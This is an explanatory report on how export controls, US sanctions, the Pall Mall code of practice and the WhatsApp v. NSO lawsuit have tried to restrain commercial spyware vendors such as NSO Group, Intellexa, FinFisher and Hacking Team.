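A foreign police force is a "government end user", so whether the seller needs a licence depends first on the force's country. ACE does not cover sales of the tool to government end users in Country Group D, the American regulations' list of countries that raise concerns about national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. A sale to a police force in the United Arab Emirates would therefore need a licence. France is outside the group, so ACE covers a sale to the French police unless the seller knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a computer without permission from the computer's owner, operator or administrator. The French police could buy it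 under ACE to test their own network. If they wanted it for breaking into suspects' phones, the seller would need a licence even if a French judge had approved the hacking, because ACE has no provision for warrants.

Country Group D also includes a few friendly governments. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for “Cybersecurity Items”* (2022) names Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, and explains that the final rule narrowed what government users there can receive. Police may receive "digital artifacts", meaning traces of an attack found on a computer, to investigate attacks on banks, hospitals and certain other organisations that get favourable treatment under the rule. They cannot receive the testing tool itself under ACE, although a national cyber incident response team can receive it for responding to incidents.

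Selling an intrusion tool to a private company in China probably requires a licence. ACE, the American licence exception for cybersecurity exports, generally excludes both private and government buyers there because China is in the parts of Country Group D that cover national security concerns and arms embargoes. There are exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to incidents, and for banks, insurers, civilian medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies. Even a state-owned Chinese bank could therefore receive the tool under ACE, because the definition of a government end user leaves out these institutions. Other American restrictions could still block the sale.

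A freelance researcher in China who is acting on the government's behalf counts as a government buyer. One company told BIS that this would discourage cooperation with foreign researchers, since it would have to check their affiliations before talking to them. BIS kept the requirement because governments in Group D could otherwise use freelancers to get the items.

Many testing tools also contain strong encryption, so a separate exception for encryption products may apply to them. The 2022 rule extended the restriction on unauthorised use to penetration tools and some related products exported under that exception. Otherwise, a vendor could have avoided the restriction by adding encryption to its tool.

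### The EU's human-rights catch-all

The EU's dual-use regulation is directly binding in all member states, but each state issues its own licences. The current version took effect in September 2021. Its control list includes the Wassenaar entries, and Article 5 adds a catch-all control for surveillance products that the list does not cover.

Article 5 applies to "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as dual-use items specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item of this kind if the authorities tell the exporter that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that learns of such a risk through its own checks must inform the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

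According to Bromley and Brockmann, nobody has reported any use of Article 5. SIPRI found that by October 2024 only five member states had used a further option to make licences automatic for some unlisted surveillance items. Article 5 may be worded too narrowly, since it requires both a product designed for covert surveillance and a link to repression. It also depends heavily on exporters reporting problems with their own customers.

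Some EU companies do seem to sell products that Article 5 could cover. At least 15 companies in the EU make forensic tools for seized phones and computers, but SIPRI found only two reported licence applications for exporting them in 2021 and 2022. It suggested that the companies might be selling products that fall just short of the list's technical thresholds.

Britain no longer applies the EU regulation in most of its territory, and it has made more use of its own catch-all control on unlisted items. In 2022 it extended that control from armed forces in embargoed countries to their police, security and intelligence services as well, and it added China to those countries. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used the widened control on exports of several kinds of surveillance technology.

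EU data suggest that some member states sometimes refuse export licences for intrusion software. In 2017, member states approved 16 and refused 13. Licences or applications numbered between 7 and 25 a year from 2015 to 2022. The figures don't separate spyware from testing tools, and only 14 member states supplied data for 2022.

### Italy and Hacking Team

Italy, Germany and Israel were home to three of the best-known spyware vendors, and each government had the power to refuse exports.

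Hacking Team, a Milan company, sold spyware called Remote Control System. In 2014 Citizen Lab linked it to attempts to hack Ethiopian journalists, some of them in the United States. That autumn, before the EU's new control-list entries took effect, Italy's economic development ministry used a catch-all control to require licences for the company's exports, citing the risk of repression. Hacking Team lobbied its contacts in the government, and the ministry soon relented.

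In 2015, with the controls on intrusion software in force, the ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell to many countries without applying for each deal. That July, a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's internal files. The customers in the files included government agencies in Sudan, Ethiopia, Bahrain, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

Italy revoked the global licence in the spring of 2016, about nine months after the leak. Hacking Team could still apply for permission to sell to individual countries outside the EU, and sales within the EU needed no licence. Many of the sales in the leaked files predated the entries, so the licensing system was not responsible for all of them. But the ministry had identified the human rights risk in 2014 and still gave the company the most permissive kind of licence a few months later.

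### Germany and FinFisher

FinFisher, based in Munich and formerly part of the Gamma group, sold spyware called FinSpy. In 2017 people copied a website for the Turkish opposition's protest march and used the fake site to offer visitors an Android app containing FinSpy. The German government said it had licensed no exports of intrusion software since the entries took effect. If that was right, somebody had either exported FinSpy without a licence or passed on an older copy. Researchers who examined the app thought its code was too recent to be an older copy.

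Four organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the news site Netzpolitik, filed a criminal complaint against FinFisher in 2019. Police searched premises in Germany and Romania the next year. The company filed for insolvency early in 2022, after prosecutors had moved to seize its money. In May 2023 the Munich public prosecutor charged four former managers with exporting surveillance software without a licence. The prosecutor alleged that they had agreed to a deal worth more than €5 million to supply Turkey's intelligence service and had disguised it as a sale to a company in Bulgaria.

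Germany's controls therefore did more than Italy's. The licensing rule let prosecutors bring charges without proving who had hacked whom, which criminal hacking laws would have required. If the allegations are true, the rule didn't prevent the sale. FinFisher's software was in use in Turkey years before any arrest or charge. The case also depended on outsiders who found the spyware in the wild and worked out whose it was.

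### Israel and NSO Group

NSO Group needs the approval of Israel's Defence Ministry to sell Pegasus abroad. Under a 2007 law, a defence exporter needs one licence to market its product to a foreign customer and another to deliver it. NSO has often cited this supervision as proof that its sales are responsible.

Israel's defence ministry approved sales to governments that went on to target critics. Customers for NSO's Pegasus spyware have included agencies in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Mexico. After a staff member received a Pegasus message, Amnesty International supported a lawsuit to make the ministry revoke NSO's export licence. A Tel Aviv court rejected the suit in July 2020. It found that the petitioners had not proved that NSO's software was behind the message, and it described the ministry's checks as rigorous.

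*The New York Times* reported in January 2022 that Israel had used permission to buy Pegasus as a diplomatic reward, and that countries such as Mexico and Panama had moved closer to Israel's position at the United Nations after getting it. It also reported that the ministry declined to renew the Saudi licence in 2020, but that the Saudis regained access after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman telephoned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Netanyahu's spokesperson denied that he had traded spyware for political favours. In the newspaper's account, the licensing office recognised the risk but was overruled by people with other priorities.

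The biggest change came in November 2021, when the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist* reported that the Defence Ministry had cut the number of countries approved for cyber exports from 102 to 37. The new list left out Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico. Most of the remaining countries were Western democracies. India also stayed, although forensic tests had found traces of Pegasus on the phones of Indian journalists. In December the ministry tightened the declaration that foreign buyers must sign, so that they could no longer count criticism of the government as terrorism or serious crime.

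Israel made the cut about three weeks after the United States added NSO to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The timing suggests that foreign pressure influenced the decision more than years of reports about abuse had. The cut probably reduced Israeli vendors' sales, but the American restriction came in the same month, so it is difficult to say how much of NSO's later financial trouble came from Israel's decision.

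### Why governments approved abusive sales

Export controls grew out of attempts to keep weapons and sensitive technology from rival states. The Wassenaar guidelines recommend that a government exporting conventional arms consider whether there is a "clearly identifiable risk" that the buyer will use them to violate human rights. The guidelines make no such recommendation for dual-use items, and spyware is on the dual-use list. SIPRI thinks "single-use" would be a better label, because only police and intelligence agencies have a use for these products.

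EU law requires member states to consider human rights before they approve dual-use exports, but only when the buyer is an armed force, an internal security force or something similar. A sale to a private company that does hacking for a government might escape the check. The criteria come from the rules on arms exports and contain little about the safeguards a country should have before it gets spyware, such as courts that review requests to use it. Exporters in many states can also challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show that the product could contribute to a serious violation. Bromley and Brockmann note that the link between product and violation is less direct for spyware than for military equipment.

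Officials decide whether to license a sale before the customer has used the product, and they learn little afterwards. Spyware is unusual because officials could still act after the sale, since customers need new exploits whenever phone makers fix the old flaws. A government could require a licence for that support and refuse it to a customer that abused the product. But routine technical support falls outside the Wassenaar and EU controls on technical assistance. Germany does have national controls on support for surveillance tools already exported.

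Vendors can also choose where to export from. Intellexa, whose founder is a former Israeli intelligence officer, sold its Predator spyware through companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia, which put the sales outside Israel's licensing. Greece admitted licensing it to export Predator to Madagascar. NSO's former owner, the investment firm Novalpina Capital, said NSO also held licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied this. The entries on intrusion software do not require a licence for transfers between EU member states.

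Resellers make it harder for officials to identify the real customer, and officials who do not know the buyer cannot assess what it will do. Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* covers an Atlantic Council report which found that ten resellers had helped NSO sell Pegasus to governments.

The controls are also hard to apply when a vendor keeps its spyware on its own servers and lets a foreign agency use it over the internet. States disagree about whether providing that access is an export and who the exporter is. Hacking for hire is even harder to cover, because the customer may receive only stolen data and no software.

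Governments' own interests probably explain more than these gaps do. Police and intelligence agencies buy from the same companies they are supposed to supervise, and a government that relies on a local vendor has a reason to keep it in business. Italy could have refused Hacking Team a global licence under its existing rules, and Israel could have refused to license sales to Saudi Arabia.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

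The Wassenaar Arrangement does not appear to have changed its intrusion-software entries in recent years. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updates for lasers, cameras and parachutes. Neither statement mentions spyware. The next plenary is scheduled for December 2026.

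Changing the list has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because every participant has a veto. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, Russia blocked several additions, and a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted the controls on their own instead. In September 2025 the EU for the first time added items to its own list that no international export-control group had agreed on. It could in principle do the same for spyware, but so far it has had other priorities. A September 2026 update added items for chipmaking and advanced computing, among other things, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

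The EU has strengthened its test for refusing an export licence. Since April 2025, member states should refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item to "facilitate" internal repression, whereas the earlier text required a risk that the buyer might use it to commit such repression. The change matters for spyware because it helps security services find people whom they then arrest or torture by other means.

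Practice may be slower to change. Human Rights Watch obtained trade data showing that at least six EU states, including Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland and Poland, had sold surveillance technology to more than two dozen countries with records of human rights violations, according to *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (The Star, May 2026). The data cover surveillance technology in general, so they do not show how much of the trade was spyware.

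The main development in Israel was that American investors bought control of NSO in 2025. The company said its headquarters would remain in Israel and the Defence Ministry would continue to supervise it. In August 2025 the United States passed a law requiring BIS to report to Congress each year on export licences, but the public will see only aggregate figures.

The most recent attempt at common standards is a voluntary code of practice for states from the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024 to deal with the trade in hacking tools. States that endorse the code commit to licensing exports only to a specific end user for a defined lawful purpose, and to considering the risk of repression. By March 2026, 27 states had endorsed it, including Italy, Germany, Greece and the United States. Israel and India had not, and SIPRI's survey found that 16 of the 43 companies making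 spyware were in those two countries.

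## What have sanctions done to companies that sell spyware?

A government can refuse export licences only to companies under its own jurisdiction, so the United States had no say when Israel licensed NSO's Pegasus or Greece licensed Intellexa's Predator. From 2021 it instead used sanctions to cut foreign vendors off from American goods, money and customers. The sanctions hurt both NSO and Intellexa, but the rest of the spyware trade continued, partly with American money. Since 2025 the United States has eased some of the restrictions.

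### What each American measure cuts off

On 4 November 2021 the Commerce Department added NSO and Candiru, another Israeli vendor, to the Entity List. According to *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (BIS, 2021), both had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists and activists, among others. *Recent Additions to Entity List Part of Broader U.S. Effort Targeting Spyware* (Capito, Van Grack and Wren, 2021) describes the move as part of an accelerating campaign against companies that sell hacking services to governments with poor human rights records.

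Listed companies' licence requirement covers ordinary technology as well as hacking tools, so an American-made server, a laptop running Windows and an exploit written in Virginia would all need a licence. BIS will normally refuse applications concerning NSO and Candiru, which face a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). In July 2023 the Commerce Department added Intellexa and Cytrox, which developed Predator, to the list.

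The Entity List restricts exports to a company. It does not stop Americans from buying the company's products or investing in it, and both gaps mattered later.

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) covers the spyware that the government itself buys. Its central rule, as quoted by MeriTalk, is that federal agencies "shall not make operational use of commercial spyware" if they determine that it poses significant security risks to the government, or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or person. A foreign government's use of the product against activists or Americans is a warning sign. Agencies also consider whether the vendor has cancelled its contracts with customers who abused the product.

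The order is narrower than a ban. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) points out that it leaves out spyware the government writes itself and does not mention state or local police. A federal agency may still buy commercial spyware if it decides the risks are acceptable.

In February 2024 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to people it believed had misused spyware, to those who had helped with the misuse or profited from it, and to their close relatives. It applied the policy to 13 people that April. Visa records are confidential, so the department did not name the 13, and outsiders cannot tell how many people the policy now covers.

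The Treasury's asset freezes are the harshest of these measures. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five Intellexa companies, the founder Tal Dilian, and Sara Hamou, a specialist in setting up offshore companies. It added five more people and another company that September. As with the later freezes against Operation Zero, Americans may not invest in these companies or buy from them. Many foreign banks also avoid sanctioned customers because they need access to dollars.

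### NSO's decline and sale

In November 2021, within weeks of NSO's listing, the rating agency Moody's warned of a growing risk that the company would default on about $500 million of debt. In August 2022 NSO laid off about 100 of its roughly 700 employees, and its chief executive and co-founder, Shalev Hulio, stepped down. L3Harris, the American contractor that owns Trenchant, negotiated that year to buy NSO's technology, but gave up after the White House objected.

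At the 2025 WhatsApp trial, NSO's chief executive testified that the company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. NSO had a reason to look poor, since a jury was about to set damages. Its sale price is better evidence of its financial condition. A 2019 buyout valued NSO at about $1 billion, and the American investors who bought control in 2025 reportedly paid tens of millions.

The Entity List was one of several causes of NSO's financial troubles. Israel also cut the number of approved customers that month, and NSO was facing lawsuits from WhatsApp and Apple and a summer's worth of damaging press about Pegasus. Still, Rep. Summer Lee (2026), a Pennsylvania Democrat and critic of NSO, dates the company's "severe financial decline" from the listing.

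Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, leads NSO Group's new owners. The company's executives hope that American ownership will help get it off the Entity List and back into the American market, according to Kabri in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*. In November 2025 NSO announced that its new chairman would be David Friedman, who was ambassador to Israel in President Trump's first term and had earlier been Trump's bankruptcy lawyer. Friedman has promised to use his ties to Trump to recruit American police agencies as customers.

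NSO's lobbying fees came to at least $7.6 million between 2020 and 2024, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). NSO has argued that the listing was "entirely political" and that Biden's officials never explained it, though the Commerce Department published its reasons at the time. The lobbying has achieved little so far. In May 2025, National Security Council officials turned NSO's lobbyists away, complaining that they had not been open about why they wanted to meet. Removal from the list requires a review by several departments, including Commerce, State and Defense, and NSO still appears to be on it in December 2026.

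Panagiotopoulos suggests that NSO could make the listing redundant by becoming an American company, because the list covers only foreign ones. That seems only partly right. A new American company could sell Pegasus to American agencies without breaching the listing. But NSO's headquarters are in Israel, and sending American technology there would still need a licence while the Israeli company stayed listed.

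### Intellexa under sanctions

Researchers can roughly measure how much governments use Predator by tracking some of the servers and domain names that deliver it. The first results after the sanctions were encouraging. In July 2024 SC Magazine reported that Clement Lecigne, a researcher at Google, thought the sanctions had probably driven away some of Intellexa's customers and harmed its relations with the companies that sold it exploits. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, saw a significant decline in Predator activity over the same period.

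Recorded Future and other researchers had also been publishing details of Intellexa's servers, which forces an operator to replace them. The sanctions and the exposure came at nearly the same time, so nobody can say how much of the decline each caused.

Intellexa then moved to new servers that were harder to detect, and by September 2024 customers were using Predator in countries including Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to SecurityWeek. In June 2025, CyberScoop reported that activity was still below its earlier level, but that Recorded Future had found a previously unknown customer in Mozambique. The Record's *Researchers find Predator spyware is being used in several countries, including Iraq* reported in December 2025 that use seemed to have slowed during the year, but that a change in how Intellexa named its domains might be hiding some of that use.

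Intellexa's supply lines also survived sanctions. Recorded Future (2025) used trade records to identify a firm that had helped ship Intellexa's products to clients and was connected with a group of companies in the Czech Republic. Companies in Kazakhstan and the Philippines appeared to have imported some of the products.

Google linked Intellexa to at least 15 of the roughly 70 zero-days its researchers had documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. Some of those 15 predate the sanctions, so the count is weak evidence that Intellexa kept up its old pace afterward, but it shows that the company had a good supply of exploits.

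On 30 December 2025, four weeks after Google's warning, the Treasury removed three of the seven sanctioned people from its list. They were Hamou; Merom Harpaz, whom the Treasury had called a top executive; and Andrea Gambazzi, whose company held the distribution rights to Predator. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* reports that officials had described the September 2024 sanctions, which covered Harpaz and Gambazzi, as a blow against an "opaque web of corporate entities".

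The official explanation was that the three had petitioned for removal and had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa. Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026) quotes those words from the Treasury's statement to Reuters. In CyberScoop's *Treasury removes Intellexa spyware-linked trio from sanctions list*, an American official said that sanctions get part of their power from the government's willingness to lift them.

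The official had a point, since a person who can never get off the list has little reason to leave the company. But the Treasury did not publish the evidence that the three had left. Five Democratic senators complained in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that the Treasury had lifted the sanctions without giving a briefing on Intellexa that committee staff from both parties had requested on 10 December. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab thought people in the spyware industry would conclude that the right lobbying could let them avoid the consequences.

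On 26 February 2026 a Greek court did what American sanctions could not, convicting four people linked to Intellexa, including Dilian, of illegal access to computer systems and of breaching data protection and the secrecy of communications. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that they face up to eight years in prison. One of the four was Hamou, whom the United States had removed from its sanctions list two months earlier. The conviction concerned earlier conduct, so it does not contradict the Treasury's finding that Hamou had since left, but it made the timing of the removal awkward.

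### Deterrence or displacement

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has tried to count the participants in the spyware trade. Roberts, Herr and colleagues (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them*, listed 435 vendors, investors, suppliers and others in 42 countries. Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025), in *Mythical Beasts*, raised the total to 561 in 46 countries.

The trade grew less than the increase suggests. The data go back to 1992, and only 43 of the 130 new entries date from 2024. The rest existed earlier, but the researchers had not found them. Only four of the 130 were vendors.

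Graham and colleagues counted 31 American investors in spyware companies in 2024, up from 11 the year before. The increase came in the year when the United States was imposing its toughest sanctions. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* gives the next largest totals as 26 in Israel and 12 in Italy. These totals don't measure how much money was invested, and several investors may have joined the same deal.

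In early 2025 an American company, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List for more than three years. Graham and colleagues call this an "enforcement gap", though there may have been no rule to enforce, because the list restricts exports to a company, not investment in it. According to Tech Policy Press, Candiru hired a Washington law firm between 2021 and 2024 to try to get off the list.

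When spyware vendors change their names or move between countries, it is weaker evidence that sanctions displace them than critics of sanctions often suggest. Candiru is now called Saito Tech, but it had changed its name several times before 2021, and its Entity List entry included Saito Tech as an alias. Hacking Team became Memento Labs in 2019, before the United States had listed any of these companies. Graham and colleagues found that vendors renamed themselves and relocated at a roughly constant rate through 2024. They seem to have done this all along to avoid licensing rules, journalists and lawsuits.

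A better argument for displacement is that the customers are still there. Many governments buy hacking tools on the open market because they cannot build their own, according to Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts Investigating the Role of Intermediaries* (2026). If NSO cannot serve them, another vendor can. Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and, for the first time, attributed more of them to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups, according to Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google’s List of Zero-Day Exploits*. These figures don't suggest that the industry is shrinking, but they cover only attacks that somebody noticed and could trace, so part of the change may come from better detection of vendors.

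Skilled people also move to new companies. After NSO was blacklisted, Hulio said he was finished with spyware, and Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, found him in a network of cybersecurity ventures with old NSO colleagues. If those companies really do defensive work, that is a success for the sanctions, but an outsider would find it hard to check what they do.

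The evidence that sanctions worked is strongest for the companies the United States named. NSO lost most of its value, and Intellexa lost customers and suppliers. Sanctions may also have changed how unlisted vendors behave. Paragon, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware called Graphite, presented itself as a more ethical alternative to NSO. In 2025 WhatsApp found that somebody had targeted about 90 of its users with Graphite, including journalists and activists in Italy. Paragon told the newspaper *Haaretz* that it had ended its contract with the Italian intelligence agencies after they declined its offer to help find out whether they had spied on a journalist. That is Paragon's account, but a company that hoped to sell to American agencies under Executive Order 14093 had a good reason to drop such a customer.

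On this evidence, sanctions can badly damage a single vendor, especially one that depends on American components or Western lenders. But they have not made spyware scarce, and a government that lost access to Pegasus after 2021 could still find another supplier.

### The sanctioning government as a customer

The United States has punished spyware vendors while buying from some of them. The FBI secretly obtained Pegasus for testing in 2019 and seriously considered using it. *The New York Times* reported that on 8 November 2021, days after the United States put NSO on the Entity List, a government contractor signed a secret deal for another NSO product, a tool for locating phones. The White House said it knew nothing of the deal and asked the FBI to investigate. The FBI found that the contractor had been working for the FBI itself, and said the contractor had misled it.

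In September 2024, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary. The Biden administration issued a stop-work order in October, a week after the contract became public, to check whether it complied with Executive Order 14093, according to Access Now. The private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon late that year to merge it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company. ICE reactivated the contract in August 2025, under the Trump administration.

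Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the purchase an "end run" and thought the change of ownership had let ICE get around the order. He described the order as a ban on spyware controlled by a foreign government or person. The order's test also covers security risks and misuse by foreign governments, so American ownership makes some objections easier to answer but not those raised by the Italian cases.

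On 1 April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote to Democratic lawmakers that he had approved the use of a commercial spyware tool against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers, and had certified its compliance with the order. CyberScoop reported that the lawmakers said they had received none of the many documents they requested, and that ICE's "feigned compliance" meant little without proof.

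It is unclear which tool Lyons meant. Access Now and Lee took it to be Graphite. But Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026), a report by NPR, found that the government had closed the Paragon contract on 20 January, more than two months before the letter. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner. It declined to say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party or was using another vendor's.

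In July 2026, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, gave ICE until 7 August to explain how often it had used Graphite and against whom (HSGAC, 2026). He also asked for the notices that the order requires agencies to send to the president's national security adviser. His staff had been requesting a briefing since the previous December.

Officials who defend such purchases could say that buying from spyware vendors is consistent with punishing them. The order still allowed the government to buy some spyware. It was meant to reward vendors that refuse abusive customers, which works only if the government sometimes buys from them. American police also need a court's permission to intercept communications, a protection that victims of Pegasus in Saudi Arabia or the UAE could not count on.

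This defence depends on the government telling good vendors from bad ones, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. The agency that wants the tool also certifies that the tool is safe, and nobody outside the government has seen ICE's reasoning. NSO sees an opportunity in this, and Lee reports that the company argued in recent court filings that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency could foreseeably use Pegasus. Reports early in 2026 said that the Trump White House did not plan to rescind the order, which appears to remain in force. How much the order restrains agencies depends on how strictly each one judges its own purchases.

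### The Pall Mall Process

American sanctions are one country's policy, and a new administration can reverse them. Britain and France have used the Pall Mall Process to seek common rules among many governments. Governments, technology companies and campaign groups took part in its first conference, in London in February 2024. The process covers exploit brokers and hackers for hire as well as spyware vendors.

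In April 2025 a second conference, in Paris, produced the code of practice for states. Besides export licensing, it covers how governments themselves buy and use hacking tools. States that endorse it say they will have clear laws and independent oversight for their own hacking, consider a vendor's record before buying from it, help victims, and consider penalties for those who misuse the tools. The code's four principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency.

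The code is voluntary and creates no legal duties. No organization inspects the states that endorse it or punishes those that ignore it. Endorsing it can still have some practical effect, because journalists, opposition politicians and other governments can criticize a state for breaking commitments it made in public.

More than twenty states, mostly European but also including Japan, South Korea and Ghana, endorsed the code at the start. The United States joined later. Several of these countries, including Greece, Italy and Poland, have had spyware scandals. Israel, where NSO, Candiru and Paragon began, has not endorsed it.

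Vendors have tried to gain credibility from the initiative. NSO mentions its participation in its transparency report and argues that its safeguards closely match the four principles. French and British officials told Panagiotopoulos that they had never invited NSO. The organisers had held a public consultation open to anyone, and the officials said that contributing to it did not make a company a responsible one.

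The European Union has more power than the Pall Mall Process to bind its members, but has used little of it. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short*, found in October 2026 that the EU still had no law aimed specifically at the misuse of spyware. In 2023 the European Parliament called for stronger safeguards, a fund for victims' legal costs and free technical help, but Rijtano reports that none of these exists yet. In July 2026 Citizen Lab found that someone had used Pegasus to hack Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek former member of the parliament, while he was serving on its committee of inquiry into Pegasus.

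## Can a company be held liable for break-ins its customers carried out?

Sanctions can ruin a spyware vendor, but a victim who wants compensation has to sue. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, appears to be the only plaintiff so far to take an American case against NSO Group to a verdict. It won largely because of what NSO itself did, and five months later the judge cut most of the jury's award.

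### The 2019 attack and NSO's claim to immunity

In the spring of 2019, somebody used WhatsApp to send Pegasus to about 1,400 phones. NSO had reverse engineered the WhatsApp app and built an altered version called the WhatsApp Installation Server. This version sent specially made files through WhatsApp's servers, which set up connections between users and carry their data. The files caused the target's phone to install Pegasus without any action by the owner.

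WhatsApp sued in a California federal court that October, claiming that NSO had violated the CFAA, California's equivalent law and WhatsApp's terms of service.

NSO first argued that it could not be sued. Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, and NSO said all its customers were states. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 also covers government bodies and companies majority-owned by a state, but NSO was neither. It relied instead on an older, judge-made immunity that protects foreign officials for their official acts, and argued that it had acted as its customers' agent.

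The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected NSO's claim to sovereign immunity on 8 November 2021. *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (Forrest, 2021) held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act governs immunity for every kind of organisation, so a company outside the act's definition of a foreign state has none. A state-owned company can lose its immunity when it does ordinary commercial business, and Judge Forrest, writing for the court, thought it made little sense to give a private company more protection. She also found no case in which the State Department had recommended this immunity for a foreign private company.

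The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. By then the lawsuit was more than three years old, and no court had yet weighed the evidence.

### Why it did not help NSO that customers ran Pegasus

NSO next argued that only its customers had obtained any information, because they had chosen the targets and operated Pegasus. Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence on 20 December 2024 in *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024). She found NSO liable on all three claims and left only the damages for a jury.

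Hamilton ruled that because the CFAA also covers conspiracy, NSO could not escape liability by leaving its clients to operate Pegasus. She did not discuss what NSO and each client had agreed, which may give NSO an argument on appeal. WhatsApp's lawyers had gone further, quoting NSO's own staff to argue that a customer did little more than enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. Hamilton did not need to decide whether that was right.

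Judge Hamilton relied on NSO's own actions. NSO did not deny that it must have reverse-engineered the WhatsApp app to build the installation server. After WhatsApp fixed the security hole, NSO redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection, and Hamilton treated this as enough to prove the intent that the CFAA requires. Her reasoning would be much harder to apply to someone who sold an exploit once and had no further part in its use.

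Hamilton had ruled in 2020 that NSO's access to WhatsApp's servers was not "without authorization", because anybody with a WhatsApp account may send messages through them. WhatsApp therefore had to show that NSO had "exceeded" its authorisation, which means using permitted access to obtain information that the user has no right to. NSO replied that Pegasus took its information from the phones and that WhatsApp's servers had only passed messages along.

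The CFAA is unclear on whether the information taken must come from the same computer that was accessed. Its definition of exceeding authorized access refers to information in "the computer" that the person accessed, while the offence covers information from "any protected computer". Neither side in WhatsApp's case against NSO could find a court decision that settled the point, and Judge Hamilton left it open because NSO had also taken some information through WhatsApp's servers. Before installing Pegasus, the installation server needed details of the phone's exact operating system and memory structure. It received these through WhatsApp's servers, and an ordinary user of the app could not have obtained them. A vendor whose exploit sent nothing back through the platform might have a better defence.

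NSO's handling of the evidence also hurt its case. Hamilton had ordered it to produce the Pegasus source code. Citing Israeli restrictions, NSO made some of the code available only to Israeli citizens in Israel, which was useless for a trial in California. The missing code mattered to whether a California court had power over NSO. NSO's code had passed through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019, but NSO said WhatsApp's system had picked those servers. The missing code would have shown whether that was true. As a penalty, Hamilton took it as established that NSO had chosen the California servers on purpose.

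### The damages and the injunction

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp the full $444,719 it had asked for in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. Judge Hamilton had kept the jurors from hearing evidence that some of the targets were journalists and activists, because the case concerned what NSO did to WhatsApp's servers.

The punitive award was about 376 times the compensation. The Constitution forbids grossly excessive punishment, and the Ninth Circuit has set rough limits on that basis. Where the compensation is significant, punitive damages can be up to four times as large, or up to nine times if the conduct was more egregious. They can exceed ten times only if the compensation is insignificant and the conduct "particularly egregious". NSO wanted a four-to-one ratio, and SecurityWeek (2025) reports that NSO argued WhatsApp should get no more than $1.77 million.

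The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), dated 17 October, cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensatory damages. Hamilton chose the top of the range because NSO's intrusions were repeated, deliberate and covert. She went no higher because there had not yet been enough cases on unlawful surveillance "in the smartphone era" to call NSO's conduct particularly egregious, though she thought later courts might.

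That left a total of $4,447,190, a little over a third of what NSO's chief executive said the company had lost in 2024. The sum is probably too small to deter a vendor that charges governments millions. It is small because the limits tie punitive damages to WhatsApp's own modest costs of investigating and repairing the damage.

The permanent injunction Hamilton granted in the same order is a bigger threat to NSO. It bars the company from building or selling technology that uses or imitates WhatsApp, from reverse-engineering the app and from opening new WhatsApp accounts. NSO must also delete its WhatsApp-related code. NSO said the injunction could "force NSO out of business".

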